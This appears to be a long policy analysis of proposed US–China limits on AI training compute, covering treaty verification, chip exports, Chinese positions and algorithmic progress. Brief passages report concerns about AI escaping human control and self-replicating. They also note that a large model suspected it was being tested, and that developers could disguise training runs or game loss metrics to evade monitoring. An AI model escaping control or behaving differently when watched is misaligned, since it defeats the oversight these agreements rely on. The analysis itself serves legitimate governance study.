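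The ceiling in the MIRI draft would leave governments very little time to respond to a violation. A hundred thousand H100s working at a third of their rated speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight and a half hours. Inspectors who visited every few months could not stop such a run, and continuous monitoring might only record it. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, the same cluster would need five weeks, which is enough time for a government to notice and object. But the higher ceiling would permit much more capable models, and MIRI's researchers chose a low one because nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous.

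### What happens on a breach

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspected a breach would notify the other, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and inspectors would have to be let in within 24 hours.

Under this procedure, the accused government could block both the inspection and any finding against it, because the council decides by consensus and begins with two members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. New START, the American–Russian treaty of 2010, gave each side up to 18 inspections a year that the other could not refuse. A chip agreement would need a similar quota.

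The draft also lets any member take its own "protective actions" against a dangerous project, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, and the others would promise not to retaliate. Such a threat is hard to believe between two nuclear powers. Stopping chip deliveries would be a more usable penalty, and the draft already permits it, because the technical body has to approve every chip transfer and either council member can veto its decisions. Washington could therefore halt shipments without Beijing's agreement.

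A member leaving the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons despite the sanctions that followed. They suggest that negotiators could add stronger safeguards, such as giving each country switches to permanently shut down the other's clusters, or placing important clusters in third countries that could seize them.

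### The H200 as a test of demand

Washington has already tried allowing chip sales to China, though it asked for no limits on AI in return. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review export licences case by case. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

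Hardly any of Nvidia's H200 chips reached Chinese buyers. In January Beijing told customs officers to block them, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Jordamøn (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the American export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August China began admitting small numbers under its own import licences, also granted case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

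By August, ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had received about 10,000 chips each. Washington had cleared each of them to buy up to 100,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), a later account, put the limit at 75,000 for each of roughly ten approved companies, which still adds up to about 750,000 chips. The 20,000 that had arrived equal about eight days of Huawei's output, on Epoch's estimate.

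Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that Nvidia expected no data-centre revenue from China even after those shipments. On 17 November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling H200s there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). American reluctance explains little of the shortfall before then. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

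This record weakens the case for trading finished chips for verified limits. Beijing turned down compute that came without any conditions on AI, so it would presumably not admit foreign inspectors to get the same chips. Supporters of an agreement can reply that the offer was poor. The H200 was already a generation behind, it carried a tariff, and Washington could withdraw it at any time, as it had the H20. A treaty could promise a steady supply, but a promise firm enough to reassure Beijing would also be harder for Washington to suspend after a breach.

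Beijing also seems to object to where the chips go. It wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to protect sales by Chinese chipmakers, and regulators allowed shipments to Hong Kong. According to Jordamøn, American licences required the chips to stay in China. The two governments' rules therefore blocked sales that the buyers and Nvidia wanted.

This makes step 1 in the schedule more promising than step 2. Computing power in a third country doesn't compete with Huawei in its home market, and the provider can switch it off after a breach. Chinese companies clearly want it, since Washington wrote the November rule to restrict it. That rule allows case-by-case licences, so the Commerce Department could ease access without a new law. It is less clear whether Beijing would make concessions in return, because the benefit would go to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance,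 while the government would have to admit American inspectors to data centres in China.

Beijing would probably be more interested in memory and tools, because they help Chinese chipmakers instead of competing with them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Memory and tools would also be the hardest items for Washington to recover, so the exchange is hardest to arrange at steps 3 and 4, where Beijing has the most to gain.

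### Would either government agree?

The White House's public objection, voiced by Kratsios, is to global governance. That objection would apply to parts of the MIRI draft, which would let the director-general of its technical body tighten the training limits for thirty days without anyone else's approval. It applies much less to the INF and START treaties, under which each country used its own inspectors and satellites and judged the results for itself, with no world body above the two governments. A chip agreement could work the same way, but it would still put Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and American companies would have good reason to fear for their trade secrets.

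Another objection is that Washington does not need an agreement while its lead lasts. Scher and Thiergart partly accepted this in 2024, writing that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and tight security around AI models preserved the American lead. Washington could then control the most advanced AI by regulating companies at home. Those measures look less likely to preserve the lead now that Moonshot has trained Kimi K3 on Chinese chips. If Chinese chips keep improving, the export relief Washington can offer will lose value each year, so supporters of an agreement want to bargain soon. But if McGuire is right that the gap between American and Chinese chips is widening, the same offer will be worth more later.

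Congress may prevent the president from offering China relief from chip export controls. Besides the proposed ban on Blackwell sales, senators have introduced bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A president who needed congressional approval for each large sale could not credibly promise Beijing a steady supply.

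The two governments have also kept chips and AI safety apart. At the Beijing summit in May, they discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up. Before the September summit, Beijing had dismissed the AI industry's own proposal to slow down as fearmongering. In Washington, Xi nevertheless called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthrough. Neither government has explained how the November pledge on military AI will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

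Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The incident channel and the military pledge resemble the early stages of the MIRI plan, which begins with joint statements and secure communications. Those stages also include limited declarations of chips, followed by confidential yearly disclosures of the locations and capacity of the largest data centres. Washington could propose those disclosures without releasing any chips, and Beijing's answer would show whether it would let outsiders see its compute on any terms.

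## What Chinese officials and experts say about thresholds and hardware controls

The Chinese government has published a good deal about AI risk, and nearly all of it describes compute as something China and poorer countries need more of. None of the government's main texts on international AI governance proposes a ceiling on training. Chinese officials often object sharply to American control over chips. It is harder to tell whether they would object to a limit that bound both countries, because nobody seems to have proposed one to them.

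### Officials: compute as infrastructure

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, addresses compute in the fourth of its thirteen points, on digital infrastructure. That point calls for faster construction of data centres, help for developing countries and "a unified computing power standard system". Diplomats could later use such a standard as a shared unit for counting compute, but the plan presents it as part of building infrastructure and covers safety in a separate point. The safety point proposes risk assessment, "categorized and tiered management", testing, sharing information about threats, and ways to trace AI services. The plan foresees standards for one physical quantity, how efficiently AI uses energy and water.

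Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation when China released its AI action plan, as CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025) reported. The World AI Cooperation Organization was established in Shanghai in 2026. Chinese writers present it as a response to what developing countries want, and those countries' governments will presumably expect it to provide computing power before they expect quotas. In July 2026 China released an action plan on international cooperation, and the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists better access to computing power among the plan's eight areas.

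Domestic policy proposals also aim to secure more compute. Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, has drafted a local AI regulation that treats the shortage of compute as a bottleneck and calls for building and scheduling computing power jointly with other regions (黄, *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*, 2026). On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, promised faster work on a basic AI law, safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, and legislation to secure the supply of data, compute and algorithms. China still has no national AI law, according to the business outlet Caixin (财新网, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). On international cooperation, Wang spoke of shared safety standards, vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response, but not compute limits (新浪财经, *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对*, 2026).

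The AI Safety Governance Framework is the official text that comes closest to compute governance. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the first version in September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), from a European standards office in China, reproduces the committee's English text. The framework recommends that China register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", or that are used in specific industries. The committee gave no number and did not explain whether "computing" meant the operations used in training or the hardware a system runs on. The framework is not binding, but a body that works with the internet regulator recommended a compute threshold for Chinese developers two years after Washington's first chip controls, so the idea cannot be taboo in Beijing.

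The framework also treats compute as something to protect. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, includes "computing power security" and "global supply chain disruption" in its summary of one group of the framework's risks. The 2024 text on supply chain disruption refers openly to countries that use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools.

Version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, gave more weight to loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the internet regulator's website, and China Daily reports that he included humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework should protect. The new version grades risk in five levels by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Training compute is not one of these factors,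 though a regulator might use it as a rough sign of intelligence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the core of the document as matching particular risks with technical countermeasures, and highlights its call for a safety assessment system. Such a system depends on tests that are still immature everywhere. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, interprets the yearly updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence without issuing new binding law.

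*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went furthest in describing the danger. In its issue of 16 November 2026, 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shortened version on the journal's website, repeated the passage word for word, so the editors evidently stood by it.

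The remedies 青原 proposes, however, are red lines, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, none of which is tied to the scale of training. The essay mentions compute twice, as infrastructure that developing countries lack and as aid that others should give them. 青原 also opposes imposing a single regulatory template on sovereign states, and advises governments to begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. In that order, a common ceiling on training runs would come very late.

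### What brings a developer under Chinese rules

Chinese AI regulation mostly applies once a company offers a product or service to the public. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file those algorithms with the internet regulator. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, extended this requirement to chatbots and image generators with the same potential and added a security assessment. They exempt research and development that has not reached the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore train a model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European Union's threshold, and use it internally without having to file it with the regulator under these rules.

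The assessment reflects Beijing's concern about the content models produce, and it is the same for models of any size. Under TC260's 2024 technical requirements, the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values". Assessors put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

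Enforcement follows the same priorities. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in the state prosecutors' newspaper, 检察日报, describes cases in which police penalised a training-data supplier for processing face images without assessing the effect on privacy, and a Shanghai prosecutor acted over an image model that would draw soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes. The article opens with OpenAI's decision in August to slow the scaling of its models because of rising risk, then turns to copyright, personal data and labels on AI-generated content. Liu Yanhong, a law professor quoted there, wants regulation of the whole chain "from data to algorithm to content", which does not include chips.

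On 26 November, 高 (2026) reported in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* that the National Data Administration had published twelve draft measures on using data to train and run models. Draft rules on ethics reviews apply to work that may endanger health, human dignity, the environment or public order, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*.

| Rule or proposal | What brings a developer under it | Compute as a criterion |
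|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules, 2022 (binding) | A recommendation service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | No |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 (binding) | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | No, though they encourage firms to share compute |
| Labelling measures, 2025 (binding) | Putting out AI-generated text, images, audio or video | No |
| Safety framework 1.0, 2024 (advisory) | A system past "a certain threshold", or in specific industries | Yes, without a number |
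| Scholars' draft law, 2024 | Critical infrastructure, effects on personal rights, or a large foundation model | Yes, without a number |
| Zhejiang University draft law, 2026 | The fit between a system's abilities, its reliability and its task | No |

### Legal scholars: two ways to define a dangerous system

The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's guide for lawyers, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Several groups of academics have written their own drafts.

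A group around Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft AI law in March 2024, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated. Article 50 counts a foundation model as "critical AI" once its compute, number of parameters and scale of use reach "a certain level". Once regulators notified a provider that its model was critical, the provider would have seven working days to register on a national platform. It would also have to set up a security office, assess risks every year and prepare an emergency plan.

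This resembles the European Union's rule for models above 10^25 FLOP, with some differences. Regulators would set the level and adjust it as technology changed, so it would go out of date less easily than a figure written into law. But the wording seems to require all three conditions together, including scale of use, so a very large model that its developer kept in the laboratory might not qualify. Such a model would be the main concern for anyone who fears loss of control during development. The threshold would bring developers under supervision without capping computing power. Another article would have developers of critical AI give priority to "secure and trustworthy physical equipment", which in Chinese policy usually favours domestic suppliers.

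Zhejiang University released its draft on 24 September 2026. Sun Xiaoxia, the professor who presented it, told 红星新闻 (*浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, 2026) that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what job people give it, not from how powerful the machine is. The draft grades capability and reliability on four levels and the job on three. Medical software that reads scans quickly and well might be safe for routine cases and dangerous for rare ones, even though the model and the compute behind it are the same.

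Sun's reasoning is a real objection to using compute thresholds to regulate products, and it does not depend on rivalry with the United States. It applies less well to the scenario in *Qiushi*, where the danger is that a system acts entirely outside its assigned task. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by a large group of Chinese researchers, proposes licensing and registering AI according to a "negative list" of activities that need permission. The authorities could choose to add training runs above a given size to such a list.

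### Scientists, state laboratories and companies

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have publicly supported thresholds through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers that began in 2023. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed the first statement alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked governments to register models above a capability threshold and to monitor large data centres.

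The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, set out red lines. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take part in cyberattacks that cause serious harm. The signatories included Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance. They also wanted every country to immediately begin registering models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". Registration would again be domestic, with each government watching its own developers. By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the emphasis had moved to verifiable red lines for how AI systems behave.

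These people signed in their own names, and their views do not commit the ministries some of them advise. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is closer to the state. In 2025 it published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI that sets red lines, which a model must not cross, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. Both are based on a model's tested abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. Researchers at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance treat compute as a question of fairness, because a few countries and companies hold most of it while developing countries lack infrastructure and pay high prices.

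Chinese companies have made promises about risk without accepting any limit on scale. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Each company chooses its own measure. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It also quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Neither company has necessarily broken a promise, since "self-training" can mean much less than a system that rewrites itself without supervision. But it seems unlikely that either would volunteer for a limit on the compute such work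 needs.

Companies also have a commercial reason to measure safety by something other than model size. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish the weights of their leading models, the numbers that let anyone run them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have argued that open models are safer partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. A threshold that triggered extra duties for large models would apply to those releases.

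### What Chinese officials call containment

President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set national quotas for chips and controlled the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations. On the day the rule was announced, China's commerce ministry condemned it as an abuse of export controls and an overextension of national security. The ministry was responding to a compute threshold, but one that the United States had written alone and applied to other countries' access.

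Later statements make the same distinction. 青原 attacks "unilateral export controls" and "small circles" of states that bypass the United Nations, and blames them for the loss of trust between the major powers. According to the essay, this loss of trust has held up cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Someone looking for an opening to negotiate could take this to mean that easing the controls would make safety cooperation easier. But the argument is also a convenient excuse, and the essay offers no commitment in return for easing them.

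Chinese officials have mainly expressed suspicion of controls built into hardware, most notably in 2025, when they alleged that Nvidia's H20 chips might contain backdoors. That dispute was about American functions in American chips, so it does not show how Beijing would treat a meter or location check that Chinese engineers designed for Chinese chips.

Chinese commentators disagree about how much chips still matter. 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, describes an industry consensus that the hard constraint on computing power has moved "from lacking chips to lacking electricity". That may be true in the United States, but in China, where executives complain about chips and high-bandwidth memory is scarce, the claim seems to reflect confidence more than actual conditions. If Chinese officials came to believe it, they would see less value in any offer of foreign chips.

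### Does silence mean refusal?

When Chinese documents don't mention compute, Western readers sometimes infer that Beijing has rejected limits on it. The records of the September and November summits are a good test of this inference because each government published its own account.

The Chinese statement on the September summit was one page long and "light on details", according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent listed checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions as expected items on the American agenda. China's public summary mentioned neither and described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

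The same difference appeared at a dinner in New York on 11 November. Bessent again spoke of exchanging norms for testing models. 凤凰卫视's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reported that Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, spoke of managing differences and of cooperation in trade, technology and culture. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs found that the Chinese record of that meeting is short and adds little detail.

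Pre-release testing is the most useful item for judging what an omission from the September summary means. China already requires such testing at home for generative AI services that can shape public opinion, so its absence from the summary is very unlikely to mean that Beijing rejects the practice. More likely, the Chinese side did not want to endorse an American list before talks, or thought the matter too minor for a summit text. An omission from a readout is therefore poor evidence of refusal, and it is even weaker evidence for compute limits, because the American accounts leave them out too. As far as either government has disclosed, Washington did not offer a ceiling at any of the three meetings, and Kratsios's attack on "global governance" suggests it did not want to.

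The lack of an offer does not fully explain why China has not proposed limits on compute. Beijing wrote the Global AI Governance Action Plan itself and could have included them. Its drafters could draw on the European threshold, the scientists' Beijing statement and their own standards committee's recommendation, but they wrote about building data centres instead. China has also shown that it will publish a specific AI limit when it accepts one, though it has published none for compute. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese account of their meeting said so.

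In the documents, Chinese officials have not refused reciprocal limits on compute, but they have passed up several chances to suggest them, and their statements about compute tend to favour expansion. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in October that the two countries have the ability and the responsibility to develop and manage AI well together, according to a headline in 财新网, but that statement is compatible with almost any position on chips.

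A domestic registration threshold would be the smallest step, and Chinese officials, scientists and legal scholars have each proposed one. It would not need American consent or foreign inspectors. If the government's own draft of the AI law keeps a compute criterion and sets a number for it, Chinese regulators will have to start collecting figures on the country's largest training runs. They would need those figures before they could declare anything to the United States.

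## The case that compute limits will fail whoever makes the chips

Figures on the largest training runs help a regulator only if they indicate what the resulting models can do. Sceptics of compute governance think they are becoming a less reliable indicator. If a developer can train a model with a dangerous ability using a small fraction of the operations needed two years earlier, a ceiling on operations will fail whether the chips come from Nvidia or Huawei.

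The best evidence for this case comes from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed in early December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two of the main American laws on advanced AI, both use 10^26 FLOP as their threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that even a developer with no restrictions on its research might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above that threshold.

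### Better algorithms and better data

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability, and usually includes gains from better data as well as better methods.

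The standard estimate used to be that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability threefold a year. Ho and colleagues derived that figure in 2024 from the pretraining of models released between 2012 and 2023, and the MIRI treaty draft relies on it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training. Its 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and the article warns that the best guess might change from day to day. Progress is hard to measure because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

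Developers who are catching up may gain even faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any developer had used to reach each of several scores on a benchmark index between 2023 and 2025. That minimum fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the analysis combined the scores. Its overall estimate, which also weighs other research, is 20-fold a year. The post also reports that a model from Alibaba's Qwen family outperformed one released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the method is noisy, and the annual rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold.

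Much of the gain in training efficiency seems to come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public data sets and model designs of 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better designs cut it 3.7-fold, for a combined factor of about 44, or a little under twofold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and they suspect that data quality matters less for big models. Either way, inspectors cannot count improvements in data as they can count chips.

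### A fixed cap after two years

Suppose two governments agree today to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run at the cap in December 2028 will achieve what a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP achieves today. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, the newest estimate that covers the whole of training, it will match a run of 10^28 FLOP today. A million H100s working at a third of their rated speed would need most of a year for the larger run.

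| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^26 FLOP cap permits after two years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Pretraining of very small models | 1.9-fold | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 9 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 10^28 (4 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^29) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with abilities that others have reached | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 4 × 10^28 (4 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^30) |

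The last row probably overstates what a cap would permit. Developers that are behind benefit from knowing that something is possible and from training on the output of stronger models. If the cap held everywhere, no developer would be far enough ahead to give the others either advantage.

The governments could lower the cap each year to keep the capability of permitted models constant. At the tenfold rate, the cap would have to fall to 10^24 FLOP by December 2028. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months takes about 39,000 H100s, again at a third of their rated speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take fewer than 400, which would draw under 300 kilowatts before cooling. A cap that kept up with better algorithms would soon apply to clusters too small to see from outside.

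Proposals also conflict over whether to raise or lower compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues want to raise the European Union's threshold, while Anthropic has urged American lawmakers since June to lower theirs from 10^26 to 10^25. A single threshold cannot both rise to keep the number of regulated models manageable as training runs grow and fall to keep covering the same abilities as they take less compute to reach.

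Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Software can recognise AI training from power and network readings with about 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, according to Ansari, but accuracy falls when several providers share the work. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise what they are doing.

### Learning from a stronger model

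Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that another developer used to build a stronger model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 model took only about 4 billion.

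Distillation has limits. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A Qwen model of similar size that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1%, and one with a twentieth of the parameters scored 33.8%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI infers that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so benchmark results may overstate how quickly Moonshot caught up. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged China to be six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

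Distillation weakens export controls more than it would weaken a shared cap. Export controls leave American companies free to build ever stronger models and sell access to them, so Chinese developers always have a better model to learn from. A cap that bound both countries would stop stronger models from appearing, although existing ones would remain available. American developers can also keep their best models private. By November Anthropic had an internal model well ahead of anything it sold, and nobody outside the company could train on its answers.

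### Compute outside pretraining

Developers increasingly spend compute on reinforcement learning (RL) and on running finished models, which a count of pretraining operations misses. Data that OpenAI published in November show how much this matters. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and o3, a later model with much more RL, had 0.902. On a combined index of many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached a loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on pretraining loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3.

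A limit on training operations would have had a similar problem. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse that, and either way a treaty could count the operations used in reinforcement learning towards the total. It would be harder to count the operations used for experiments, abandoned runs and generating training data, which contribute to a model but are not part of its final run.

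A cap on training compute does not limit how many copies of a finished model a company can run. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw chip capacity grew 2.6-fold. Developers can also substitute between training compute and the compute used to run a model. The later Qwen model needed a tenth of its predecessor's training compute but cost more to run because it wrote much longer chains of reasoning.

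*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan fears that such a limit would push companies towards very heavy reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. In Anthropic's tests, misbehaviour fell from 3.19 for its smallest recent model to 2.67 for its largest. He concedes that this is preliminary, and the largest model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it would be subject to the limit.

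### Why more compute still buys more ability

Compute still matters at any given moment, because a company with ten times the chips can also use each new algorithmic improvement. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI therefore expects a tenfold gap in compute to stay close to tenfold unless the smaller company gains more from each improvement than the larger one. Distillation does favour the smaller company, but other improvements may favour the larger one. In one set of experiments Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large.

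Compute also helps to produce better algorithms. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, though he argues that we can learn little from the size of the final run. One dispute concerns how much compute contributed to recent progress in pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The pseudonymous gw (2026) replied in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and added much more compute in quick succession. If gw is right, a good deal of the sharpest recent jump came from compute.

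The record of Chinese models is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Since 2023 they have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Its analysts suspect the lag has stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute has too. Sceptics can fairly reply that seven months is a small gain for the effort put into export controls.

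### Limits that survive the objection

A fixed limit on the compute used in a training run is a poor way to permanently prevent an AI capability. It works better as a reporting threshold, because a regulator can revise the number and including a few harmless models does little damage.

A limit on the total stock of chips would work better still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. At a third of their rated speed, those chips would complete 10^26 FLOP in about two days, or about 180 such runs a year. A limit on the size of each run would therefore leave most of that capacity usable, while a limit on the number of chips would restrict experiments, reinforcement learning and running copies together, whatever the developer called them. The restriction would be loose at first, because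 the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI chips then, and a government could keep its total constant while moving chips from advertising to a single large project.

Limits on chip stocks would also slow down a government that broke the agreement, because it would have to make or buy more chips before starting a larger training run. Under a cap on training runs, it could start one the same day. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers under a cap would keep finding better methods without using them, so whoever abandoned the cap or stole the methods could catch up very quickly. They still favour a limit because they think the delay is worthwhile.

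Compute limits are better at preserving the balance between two countries than at capping how capable AI becomes, since much algorithmic progress reaches both sides. If the United States and China each kept to an agreed number of chips, better algorithms would make both more capable without necessarily changing which was ahead. That would suit governments that mainly fear each other, but not MIRI's researchers, who fear highly capable AI whoever has it.

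Agreements could instead limit what models can do. Kaplan wants to combine pretraining loss with tests of finished models, and to give outside evaluators nearly the access that employees have. These measures track a model's abilities more closely than FLOP does, but a rival state could not check them without testing unreleased models inside the other's laboratories. Developers could also deliberately worsen their loss figures with almost no commercial harm. Counting chips is cruder but needs much less access to secrets. The count must be complete, including Huawei's chips, so who makes the chips matters most for limits on chip numbers, which best withstand the sceptics' argument.

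## How much AI compute China will have, and whether time is running out

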